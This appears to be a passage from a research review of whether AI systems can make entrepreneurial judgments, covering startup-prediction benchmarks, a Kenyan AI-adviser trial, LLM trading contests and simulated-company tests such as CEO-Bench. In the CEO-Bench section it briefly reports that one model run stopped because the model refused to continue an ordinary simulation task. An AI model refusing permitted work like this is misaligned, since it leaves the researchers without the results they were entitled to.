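The models differ mainly in how often they predict success. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for about half of the founders, while DeepSeek-V3 predicted it for so few that it missed 97% of the successful ones. *Startup Success Forecasting Framework (SSFF)* reports that language models on their own predict success too often.

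Chen and colleagues say that most of the models beat human experts. At leading venture capital firms, 5.6% of the earliest investments succeed by this definition, which is 2.9 times the usual rate of 1.9%. For Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains new start-ups, the multiple is 1.7. The share of GPT-4o's picks that succeeded was 3.2 times the 9% rate in the data. Chen and colleagues warn that such multiples may not hold at the real rate of success. If GPT-4o recognised successes and failures as well at a 1.9% rate as it did in the data, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, and its multiple would rise to about 3.9.

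A more serious problem is that the investors and the models did different tasks. Investors choose among the founders who approach them and then have to persuade the best ones to take their money, while a model picks from a fixed list and no founder can turn it down. Chen and colleagues did not ask investors to judge the same anonymous careers, so VCBench cannot show whether the models outperform investors, or by how much.

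### What is left after removing the names

When only the founders' names were removed, o3's recall was 20.6%, almost three times its recall on fully anonymised profiles. Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the difference came from the model recognising founders. To test the anonymisation, they asked models to name 300 of the successful founders. Without web search, DeepSeek-R1 identified 1.3% of them, down from 17.2% before anonymisation.

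This could still matter because some models picked very few founders. In one sixth of the data, o3 correctly picked only eight successful founders. When the researchers told it to identify 300 people from the same part of the data, it named about 13. They found no names in the reasoning behind its predictions and concluded that recognition did not explain its success. But recognising a few founders would be enough to inflate the precision of a model this selective. GPT-4o's result is less vulnerable because it rests on more picks.

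*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) compared language models with a single rule that predicts success for anyone who has already sold a company or taken one public. On 900 founders, the rule had a combined score of 28.9%, higher than any model in the table. It did worse on the other 3,600 founders in the public data, where only 26 of the 106 it picked were successful. Over all 4,500, it scores about 20%, below GPT-4o and close to o3.

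Ihlamur also ran more than 120 experiments with conventional statistical models. The final model scored 28.1% on founders outside its training data. Most successful founders had not previously sold or listed a company, and their career records looked just like those of founders who failed. Ihlamur concludes that career data contain no more information to extract, but Ihlamur's own account of the competition casts doubt on this. Another team reached 36.6% on the VCBench leaderboard by training a language model with verifiable rewards, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics. The limit on what a CV can reveal about a company's future must therefore be higher than 28.1%.

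Language models lose their advantage when they have only numbers to work from. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Only 0.78% led within 18 months to a Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture funding. Unlike the Kickstarter models, which could read about each product, three Gemini models had to predict these successes from numbers such as votes and rankings, without the product's name or description. All three did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the most capable Gemini did worst.

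The patterns a model learns from can also change. The share of launches that led to a Series A fell from 1.29% for 2020 launches to 0.50% for 2022 launches, as the boom in venture funding ended. A model trained on data from the boom would have been too optimistic afterwards, as many investors were.

Live tests avoid the problem of recognition, but for now they measure early popularity. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) studied 196 start-ups that Y Combinator funded in the same batch. A count of how often Google's search results had mentioned each company before the application deadline found six of the 11 that later reported the strongest early results, such as revenue or users. A random choice would have found about one. Any AI system tested this way would have to beat the Google count before anyone could credit it with insight, and it would still take years to learn which companies lasted.

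### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Forecasts alone don't tell an owner what to change. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could help with this in a randomised trial of 640 small business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. The trial ran from May to November 2023 and included food sellers, farmers and car washes. Eighty percent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a later account by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

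The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be only 2.5%, which is hard to detect when small firms' profits vary so much from month to month. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for the 15% gain.

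The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so neither seems to explain their different results. They differed in which advice they chose to act on. Otis and colleagues attribute the losses to weaker owners following generic or misleading suggestions that they lacked the judgment to reject.

Suppose the bicycle mechanic asks an AI adviser how to get more couriers to rent. It suggests cutting the price, advertising and offering repairs on the street. All three are sensible in general, but if the couriers are really unhappy about the wait for a replacement bike, cutting the price will only lose money. The adviser has no information about the wait unless the mechanic mentions it. Prediction tests leave out the work of identifying the problem, because the researchers decide in advance what information the forecaster gets and which options to compare. A trial of advice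 includes that work, and randomly assigning which owners get the advice means that a difference in profits between the groups reflects the advice and not the kind of owner who seeks it.

The trial does not show how good GPT-4's judgment was, because GPT-4 never had to choose among its suggestions or bear the consequences of a bad one. An AI system in charge of the shop might have chosen better or worse than the struggling owners did. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and an adviser that could read a shop's accounts would have had much more information. The result is strong evidence only that even cheap, constant access to advice did not make up for the recipient's weak judgment.

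Newer trials have not yet settled whether better models change this. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups given this information found 44% more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy. This suggests that many founders have trouble seeing where AI would help, though the useful advice in this trial did not come from AI. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, have registered a trial more like the Kenyan one, using an AI mentor designed to help entrepreneurs in Kampala understand their customers, but have not published results.

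### Business ideas without a market test

All of this evidence concerns ventures that people had already thought of. To test whether AI can think of good ventures, researchers would have to collect ideas from people and from AI, launch both kinds and compare the earnings. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Existing studies either don't measure market results or begin after the business idea has been chosen. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems. Individuals with AI produced proposals as good as those of two-person teams without it, but the experiment did not measure sales. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) found that students who practised with an AI system wrote better business plans, which scored 67.6% on average against 60.5%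 for other students' plans. However, a well-written plan can describe a bad business, and the study had only 52 students and a barely significant difference (p = 0.047).

Online shops can measure sales directly. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments on seven uses of AI at an online retailer, the largest with up to 13 million subjects. In one, the retailer added AI-written product descriptions to the human-written ones. Prices stayed the same, so any change in sales came from the AI. The retailer had already chosen what to sell, so the experiment did not test whether AI could make that choice.

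An equally clean test of ideas would be expensive. If 10% of human ideas and 15% of AI ideas succeeded, researchers would need to launch nearly 700 ventures of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to assign ideas to founders at random, or one kind of idea might go to better founders. Crowdfunding could lower the cost, since the same teams could prepare campaigns for both kinds of idea and learn within weeks how much the public would pledge. Pledges would measure only the public's first reaction, but no one has measured even that so far.

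## Trading agents in real and replayed markets

Trading provides a market test, which studies of AI business ideas lack. A trader commits money and can often see within days or weeks what the decision earned. Trading involves two of the three parts of entrepreneurial judgment, estimating prospects and committing resources, but a trader chooses among assets that other people created. In public tests, agents built on language models have not reliably beaten the market, though most professional fund managers don't beat it either.

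### Why prices are hard to beat

A share price already reflects much of what competent traders know. When a company announces record profits, traders bid up its shares until they are no longer a bargain. Someone who reads the announcement the next day probably can't profit from it, even though it is accurate. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, argues that when all investors have the same information, an advantage has to come from better judgment.

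Patterns in prices also fade once people exploit them. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $101 every Friday. Traders who notice will buy it on Thursday, which pushes Thursday's price towards $101 and removes Friday's gain. This doesn't happen in chess, where the rules stayed the same however well AlphaZero learned to play. Few regularities in markets are stable, so markets suit the ceiling claim better than almost any other setting.

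### Alpha and exposure

A portfolio can beat the market without any skill, so researchers split its return into exposure and alpha. Exposure is the part that comes from holding the market as a whole or from leaning towards a common investment style. Alpha is what remains. A standard way to separate them is a regression on daily returns:

$$r - r_f = \alpha + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 G + \beta_4 W + \varepsilon$$

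Here *r* is the portfolio's return and *r<sub>f</sub>* is the return on short-term government debt. *M* is the market's return above *r<sub>f</sub>*. The other three factors are the extra returns of small companies (*S*), of growth companies (*G*) and of recent winners over recent losers (*W*). Each β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with a factor, and ε is noise.

Suppose a fund keeps 60% of its money in an index fund and the rest in government debt that pays 4%. If the index gains 14%, the fund earns 10%. If the index loses 16%, the fund loses 8%, so it beats the market by eight points. Its alpha is zero in both cases, because anyone could have earned the same returns by holding the same mixture.

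### Ninety-one runs and no significant alpha

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applied this method to six language models trading in replayed US markets. The benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, each agent received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies. It could then buy or sell at the next morning's opening price, holding at most ten stocks.

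Across 91 runs, no alpha was statistically significant. Wang also added up the absolute values of the parts of each return. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the total.

A single run is weak evidence, because the standard error of its alpha was about 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent with a real alpha of 5% a year, which most investors would be very happy with, would need about eight years of trading before its result typically became significant. The average alpha over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents as a group almost certainly had no useful edge.

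Wang also checked the agents' 9,101 decisions by replacing the stock in each one with a random stock from the same sector on the same day. If the agents had no skill at choosing stocks, their runs would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average. They ranked at the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six ranked below the 5th, both slightly more than the four or five that luck alone would produce.

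| Average return | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Rule that buys after positive headlines | +2.0% | −16.3% | +23.4% |

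All six models lost less than the index fund in 2022 by keeping much of their money out of stocks. But in 2020 the same caution came at the wrong time. The agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang emphasises that a trend-following rule with no language model earned more than every agent in both 2026 and 2020. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the rule was the best of five rules. The other four earned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, less than four of the six models did. The 2020 returns are also inflated for anyone who held stocks from this list, because Wang chose companies that are large today and so had mostly done well since 2020.

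The models could have traded on memorized prices. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall fairly accurately how individual shares had moved in 2022. Wang therefore ran each period both with real names and with the companies and dates disguised. Real names led the agents to hold more stock but did not increase the number of significant alphas.

The most important limit is the choice of models, which range from the tiny Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each decided in a single reply, without tools or long-term memory. The results are therefore evidence about simple agents that read public prices and headlines. A stronger model with time to investigate a company might do better.

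### A rule that profited from tomorrow's news

Earlier tests often reported better results, and Wang shows how one small error can produce them. Many replayed tests match headlines to prices by date, ignoring the time of day. Suppose a share closes at $100 at 16:00 and the company reports excellent earnings at 16:05. A test that matches by date lets an agent read the report and still buy at $100. If other traders push the price to $103 by the next morning, the agent gains $3 a share that nobody who waited for the news could have made.

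Wang measured the effect with a trading rule: buy a share for one day after a headline reports that earnings beat expectations or that the company raised its outlook, and bet against it after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade in 2026, or $32 on a $10,000 position. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded from the next opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points, or $6.70.

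| | Matched by date | Released at publication time |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 444 | 458 |
| Average result per trade | +32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
| Total with $10,000 per trade | about +$14,200 | about −$3,100 |
| Average after the 178 headlines published after the close | +103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

The late headlines account for all of the apparent profit. The agents in the main study did not see late headlines, and reading the news did not improve their returns. Every model that traded actively preferred stocks with good news, but the news score in its instructions had almost no correlation (0.004) with how those stocks did over the next week. When Wang hid the headlines from two of the models, they earned about as much as before.

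No existing test design avoids every problem. FinSABER, a replayed test, covers two decades and more than 100 securities, which makes one lucky year matter less, but Wang points out that the models were trained on text about those years. Live tests such as Agent Market Arena, which sends agents prices and news in real time, can't leak future information. However, a model released next year can't be tested live on the same days as earlier models.

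### Two fleets of customers' agents

Companies already run trading agents for the public. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets that their firm, DX Research Group, operated. In the first, customers funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and one language model traded twelve memecoins (coins whose value depends mostly on internet popularity) for each account over 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with 49% of its starting value. People might also have lost heavily, because the contest charged 2.3% on each trade and periodically eliminated the weakest coin, but nobody tested people under the same rules.

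The second fleet does have a comparison with human traders, but most of its agents traded with imaginary money at live prices. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Over four days in August 2026, the agents closed 41% of their trades at a profit, compared with 50% for small traders on the same exchange.

That gap is less certain than it looks. Trades made on the same day depend on the same market movements, and Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes the usual 95% intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. With 353 trades, the usual interval around the agents' win rate is about five points either way. The corrected interval would run from roughly 28% to 54%, which includes the human figure. Win rates also don't account for the size of the wins and losses.

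Other results are stronger evidence that the agents did badly. Only 15% of the agents active in one week made a profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. From 8 June to 26 July the agents together lost $217,000 at a standard fee rate, and they would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Real trading would have cost more, because the simulation assumed every order went through at the displayed price.

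The agents were especially poor at deciding how much to risk. Their median leverage was five, which means a position five times as large as the money behind it, so a fall of about 20% would wipe out that money. They used the same leverage in the calmest markets as in markets that moved 5.7 times as much. The exchange had to close 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets because the money behind them had run out, and 4.3% in the most volatile.

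The customers share the blame, since their settings strongly influenced how much leverage the agents used. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing large losses. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

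Better models may not solve the problem. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 situations from the second fleet and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. One was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model than most of those in Wang's study. It cost $203.61 to run, compared with $8.25 for a Qwen model that did equally well. But the models saw only what the fleet's agents had seen, and the test covered trades over short periods. If that information was almost useless for predicting the next few hours, better reasoning could not have given any model an edge.

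### Alpha Arena and other live contests

In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 began Alpha Arena, the best-known public contest, by giving six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days. The models received prices and market data but no news. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money.

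Ten days into the contest, both leaders had more than doubled their money. Ross (*Zero alpha*, 2025) simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, and found that about 10% of them did as well as the best model at that point. Among six independent random traders, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did so. By the end of the contest, none of the six models had done better than chance.

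Nof1's second round moved to contracts on US technology stocks. Eight models each traded in four contests of about two weeks: an ordinary one, one with defensive rules, one where they could see their rivals' results, and one with high leverage. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor.

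Qwen won the first round by making only 43 trades in 17 days, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, but it did not stay in first place. In one contest of the second round, it traded 1,418 times, while Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and gained about 35%. Either model's success in one short contest is little reason to expect success in the next. As of 27 November 2026, Nof1 had not begun its next season, in which it plans to let models search the web and reason for longer.

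Other contests have similar results. Flat Circle, a blog about AI, tracked 11 of them and found at least one profitable model in each, as expected with many entrants. The median model made money in only two of the contests. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks, and their results ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss. The models that did best at reasoning or programming were not necessarily the best traders, which fits the weak link between chatbot rankings and returns in LiveTradeBench. But six weeks of trading by ten models is too little data to rule out a moderate link.

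### Agents that beat an index

Some tests have more favourable results. In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 13 models trade 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days from March to June 2025, after the models' training data ended. They write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat a strategy of buying equal amounts of every stock and holding them. But in their results, eight of the 13 models earned more than that strategy's 0.4%, the best earned 2.5%, and all 13 had smaller losses from peak to trough than the strategy did.

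These leads are small compared with the effect of luck. Kimi-K2 averaged 1.9%, but its return varied by about 1.7 percentage points from run to run on the same market days. When StockBench changed the number of available stocks, Kimi-K2's average ranged from a loss of 4.6% with five stocks to a gain of 3.2% with ten. The models also started with only cash, while the comparison strategy was fully invested from the first day. Holding more cash could explain the models' smaller losses, and StockBench does not separate the effect of market exposure from alpha, the return that exposure doesn't explain.

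The most impressive return comes from a system that combines language models with fixed rules, but the language models directed none of the trades. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The account ran on the system's backup rules, which mainly bought the ten stocks that had risen most in recent months.

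The account was also much riskier than the index fund. Its largest fall from a peak was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund. An investor who borrowed to hold 2.4 times as much of the index fund would have earned about the same 34.5%, before interest, with a largest fall of about 15%.

Jia and colleagues tested their language models separately by replaying the period. Three versions of the system, including one with no language model, gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, so the models made little difference to the return. The replay's returns were also unrealistically high, beating the actual account by 25.8 percentage points over the dates both covered.

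Language models may do better at narrower financial tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with an AI-driven fund, asks models to predict whether companies' earnings will beat or miss analysts' forecasts. According to the Bloomberg report, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, and the firm's founder says that models tend to improve with each release. Companies often beat forecasts, so the 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a forecaster who always predicted a beat would have been right.

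### Bridgewater's AI-run fund

The strongest sign that an AI system can invest successfully comes from Bridgewater, a professional firm with its own data and staff. In July 2024 it opened a fund of about $2 billion that uses machine learning to make its decisions (Fortune, 2024). By November 2026 the AI was managing $4.5 billion. It had made money and beaten the market, though not the firm's human fund managers, according to the German financial site Finanzen.net in *Bridgewater* (2026).

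Those managers set a high standard. Bridgewater's main human-run fund, Pure Alpha, gained 18.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds*. An AI system could earn less than that and still outperform most professionals.

In 2025 Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, said that the AI fund had performed comparably to the firm's human-led strategies and that its returns were unrelated to theirs, gmt8press reported. If he is right, the fund could be valuable even without outperforming those strategies. If two strategies have the same average return and volatility but their returns are independent, putting half the money in each keeps the average return and cuts the volatility by 29%. Bridgewater's forecasting system similarly improved on prediction-market prices because it made different mistakes from the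 traders.

But Bar Dea did not disclose a return, and hedge funds do not have to publish audited results as public companies do. The growth from $2 billion to $4.5 billion doesn't measure performance either, because clients may have added money. "Beating the market" could also reflect which assets the fund was exposed to, especially if it invests in bonds, currencies and commodities as well as shares.

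People are also still involved. Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's chief investment officers, is responsible for both the AI unit and Pure Alpha, according to Institutional Investor. The fund's success would show that AI can supply much of the judgment in a well-run firm, but not that it could run the firm alone.

### What failure to beat the market shows

Most actively managed funds also do worse than the market, partly because of costs. Investors together own the whole market, so their average return equals the market's before costs and is lower after costs. An AI agent that trails an index fund might therefore be as good as a typical professional, or much worse. We could only find out by comparing it directly with people who have the same information and costs, and there is little public evidence of that kind.

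AI progress could also be hard to see in market returns. A chess program can show that it is superhuman by beating people, whose play changes slowly. A trader has to beat prices that already reflect the work of every other trader, including those with good AI systems. If AI made all traders twice as good at judging companies, prices would become more accurate and the typical trader would still not beat them. This result would fit the diminishing-returns version of the ceiling claim, but competition would cause it even if there were no limit on what AI can learn.

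A founder faces much weaker competition than a stock trader. The bicycle mechanic only needs to understand couriers better than the few other people who might rent bikes to them in the same city. That advantage can last for years if customers are loyal, and the idea may be too small for a large company to copy. The trading agents' failure to find bargains among the 56 most closely watched companies in America is therefore weak evidence that AI could not find an overlooked business opportunity.

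Some of the agents' mistakes are more informative because they would be mistakes however efficient markets were. Taking the same leverage in calm and volatile markets is bad risk management whatever prices do next, and so is trading so often that fees consume the account. These failures support the current-systems version because founders also have to commit resources and revise those commitments. But a few lines of conventional software could prevent many of them, so they are poor evidence of a lasting limit.

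The public record probably leaves out some of the best systems. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who finds one to keep quiet about it. Publishing a profitable strategy would let others copy it until it stopped working, whereas a start-up that runs a public contest gains attention even when the models lose.

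## Simulated companies run by AI agents

Researchers have built simulated companies, in which many models can start from the same position, to test whether AI agents can handle lasting decisions and slow feedback. A trader can usually sell a bad purchase the next day, but someone who runs a company has to live with earlier decisions about prices, products and spending, and may learn only months later whether they worked. In 2026 the best agents multiplied a simulated company's money more than tenfold, but they often went bankrupt in repeat runs, and a simple fixed strategy earned more.

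### How CEO-Bench works

The most detailed test, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, an imaginary company that sells software subscriptions. The agent gets $1 million and 500 simulated days. Its score is the cash in the bank at the end, and the company goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. NovaMind starts with no customers, and the agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. The agent writes programs that use these tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, rent computing capacity and negotiate with business customers. It then moves the simulation forward by a week. At the start of each week, the software around the model clears the agent's record of past actions, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes the agent has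 written for itself.

The customers belong to 26 groups, and each has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality for every price. Suppose a customer expects a quality of 40 for $12 a month and 60 for $25. If NovaMind offers a quality of 50 at both prices, the customer takes the $12 plan. If a competitor's new product then raises both expectations by 15 points, the customer cancels at the next bill, even though NovaMind's software is no worse than before. The agent sees the cancellation but has to infer the reason from sales records, support tickets and a simulated social media feed.

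The expected number of new customers from a group each day is a product of several factors:

$$\lambda = R \times D \times C \times M \times A \times Z \times (\text{advertising} + \text{referrals})$$

*R* is the company's reputation in the group and *D* is the share of the market still available. *C* is the season, *M* the state of the economy, *A* reactions to the company's own posts and *Z* temporary surges in demand. The factors multiply, so if reputation and the available market both fall by 20%, the same advertising brings in 36% fewer customers.

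Many effects are also delayed. The company pays for research projects long before they improve the product, and news about the economy arrives late. Competitors also copy successful improvements. A competitor's launch can raise customers' expectations by 20–50% of the quality NovaMind has gained from general improvements. Improvements for a single group of customers are harder to copy.

### Large gains and frequent bankruptcies

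Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows the best run of selected models from the newest version of the paper.

| Player | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | Best of 24 versions |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
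| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only the top three models finished above $1 million, and 25 of all 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Reporting only the best of three runs makes erratic models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies collapsed around day 190, so a single run was more likely to lose everything than to make a large profit. Its average over three runs was about $3.8 million, still nearly four times the starting cash. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt but never made money.

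The rankings are also unstable. On the project's June 2026 page, GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that finished above $1 million. In the newer results, GPT-5.5's best run reached $6.6 million and then lost nearly all of it. According to the June page, one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8. Results also depend on the software used to run the models. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and Sol in their makers' programming tools, Claude Code and Codex, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less.

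The stronger models managed the company differently. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors find hard to copy, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their own cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weaker models. Fable 5's best run is a fair example of committing resources under uncertainty and then adjusting, since it let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 to pay for growth and kept revising its plans until the end.

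Sol and Opus 4.8 made their money in a way a real owner might not welcome, because both had no customers left well before the end of their best runs, Sol by day 420. The score counts only cash on day 500, so a company with no future can score as well as one that is still growing. Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week, but this did not count toward its score.

### What the simple rule knew

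The baseline that beat every model uses no language model. It charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 a month for three plans and does no market research. It concentrates on one customer group, spending $6,000 a day to improve the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It rents enough computing capacity for recent usage and stops its optional spending if cash falls to $100,000.

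The rule had two advantages over the agents. First, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it over the full 500 days and reported the best one. Every run, including the models' runs, used the same random seed, a number that fixes how the simulation generates chance events, so the rule was chosen for its results in the same simulated world in which it was scored. Second, the rule advertises through whichever channel the simulator's own tables list as most effective for the chosen group, which the agents had to spend money to find out. The baseline shows that an easy way to get rich existed, but it doesn't show that a manager new to NovaMind would have found it. A fairer comparison would tune the rule on some seeds, test it on others and hide the advertising tables.

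A company following the rule made $15.8 million without ever changing its prices or target group, even though competitors kept launching products, customers became more demanding and the economy went up and down. A strategy that was good on the first day was therefore still good on the last. This rules out the explanation that the ceiling claim would give for the agents' failure, that every pattern they could have learned soon stopped holding.

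Chen and colleagues weakened Claude Sonnet 4.6's competitor in steps, and the model's results generally improved. They improved a great deal when there was no competitor at all. This does not by itself support the ceiling claim, because almost any company earns more without competition, whoever runs it. To find out whether a changing world is especially hard for AI, researchers would have to remove the competitor for human players too and compare the gains.

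When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished above its starting cash. They interpret this as weakness even at short-term goals, but 50 days may be too short for anyone to earn back the first investments. Fable 5's best run of the longer simulation was also far below $1 million on day 30.

Chen and colleagues also give a rough upper estimate of about $2.2 billion for what a player could end with, to show how much room the agents had to improve. The agents ended with less than 1% of that. No player could carry out the plan behind the estimate, because it starts every research project on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, and the company has only $1 million.

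### Two finance professionals against eleven models

CEO-Bench has no human score, so its results can't tell us whether a competent manager would do better. EnterpriseArena does include people. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, make the player chief financial officer of a consumer lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the player can make up to 20 requests for information and then take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so a player who waits until cash is short may be too late. A company that runs out of cash scores zero. For the others,

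$$\text{score} = 5 \times \text{last year's revenue} + \text{cash} - \$5{,}000 \times \text{information requests}$$

Economic conditions follow anonymised historical data. They turn bad around months 40 to 60, when most of the failed companies ran out of money.

Because failed runs score zero, dividing a model's average score by its survival rate gives the average score of the companies that survived.

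| Player | Average score | Survived | Average if it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | $152.2 million | 100% | $152 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $78.8 million | 80% | $99 million |
| GLM-5 | $29.2 million | 20% | $146 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $26.1 million | 50% | $52 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.0 million | 20% | $100 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $16.0 million | 20% | $80 million |
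| GPT-5.4 | $0 | 0% | None survived |

The published average and spread imply that the two professionals scored about $131 million and $173 million. GLM-5's company survived in only one of five attempts, but in that attempt it scored about $146 million, between the two professionals' scores. Much of the difference between people and models is therefore in reliability.

Two people are too few to represent human ability, and these two may have had an unfair advantage. Han and colleagues asked two experts, with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience in company finance, to check the simulator, including complete runs of it. They describe the two human players in the same terms, so the players and the experts appear to be the same people. The players raised large sums in the first 20 months and had a big reserve when the downturn came. Han and colleagues credit them with anticipating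 it, but they could also have prepared because they had already seen a downturn in a test run.

The models still failed, sometimes in crude ways. GPT-5.4 looked into the company's situation at the start, then did nothing in 99% of the months until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B kept requesting forecasts but never closed the books, and it tried to raise money only when its cash was almost gone. The professionals closed the books in 94% of months and asked for little other information. A few lines of ordinary code could remind an agent to check the accounts and raise money early, just as they could have limited the trading agents' leverage.

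Han and colleagues emphasise that the small Qwen3.5-9B beat its much larger relative, and conclude that size does not predict success. However, the small model survived four times out of five and the large one once, and a gap at least this wide would appear about 21% of the time if both were equally likely to survive. The models tested also date from March 2026 or earlier and predate those at the top of CEO-Bench.

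### A business school exercise

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, used a much larger human comparison group. They had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation business schools use for teaching, and compared the main commercial models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years and divides a limited research budget between an old battery, which brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery. The new one needs several years of steady funding before many customers want it, after which sales can grow very fast. The company shrinks if the player ignores the new battery, but spending too much on it too early uses up the profits that pay for the research. The simulation can also fire players for repeated losses or badly wrong sales forecasts.

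Some models had learned about the exercise in training. When Allen and McDonald asked six of the models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed advice that matched published teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its markets, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six could give useful advice about the renamed version.

The combined score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average student. More advanced models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than the average student, mostly because they protected the old business. GPT-5, for example, earned high profits but at one point stopped all research on the new battery.

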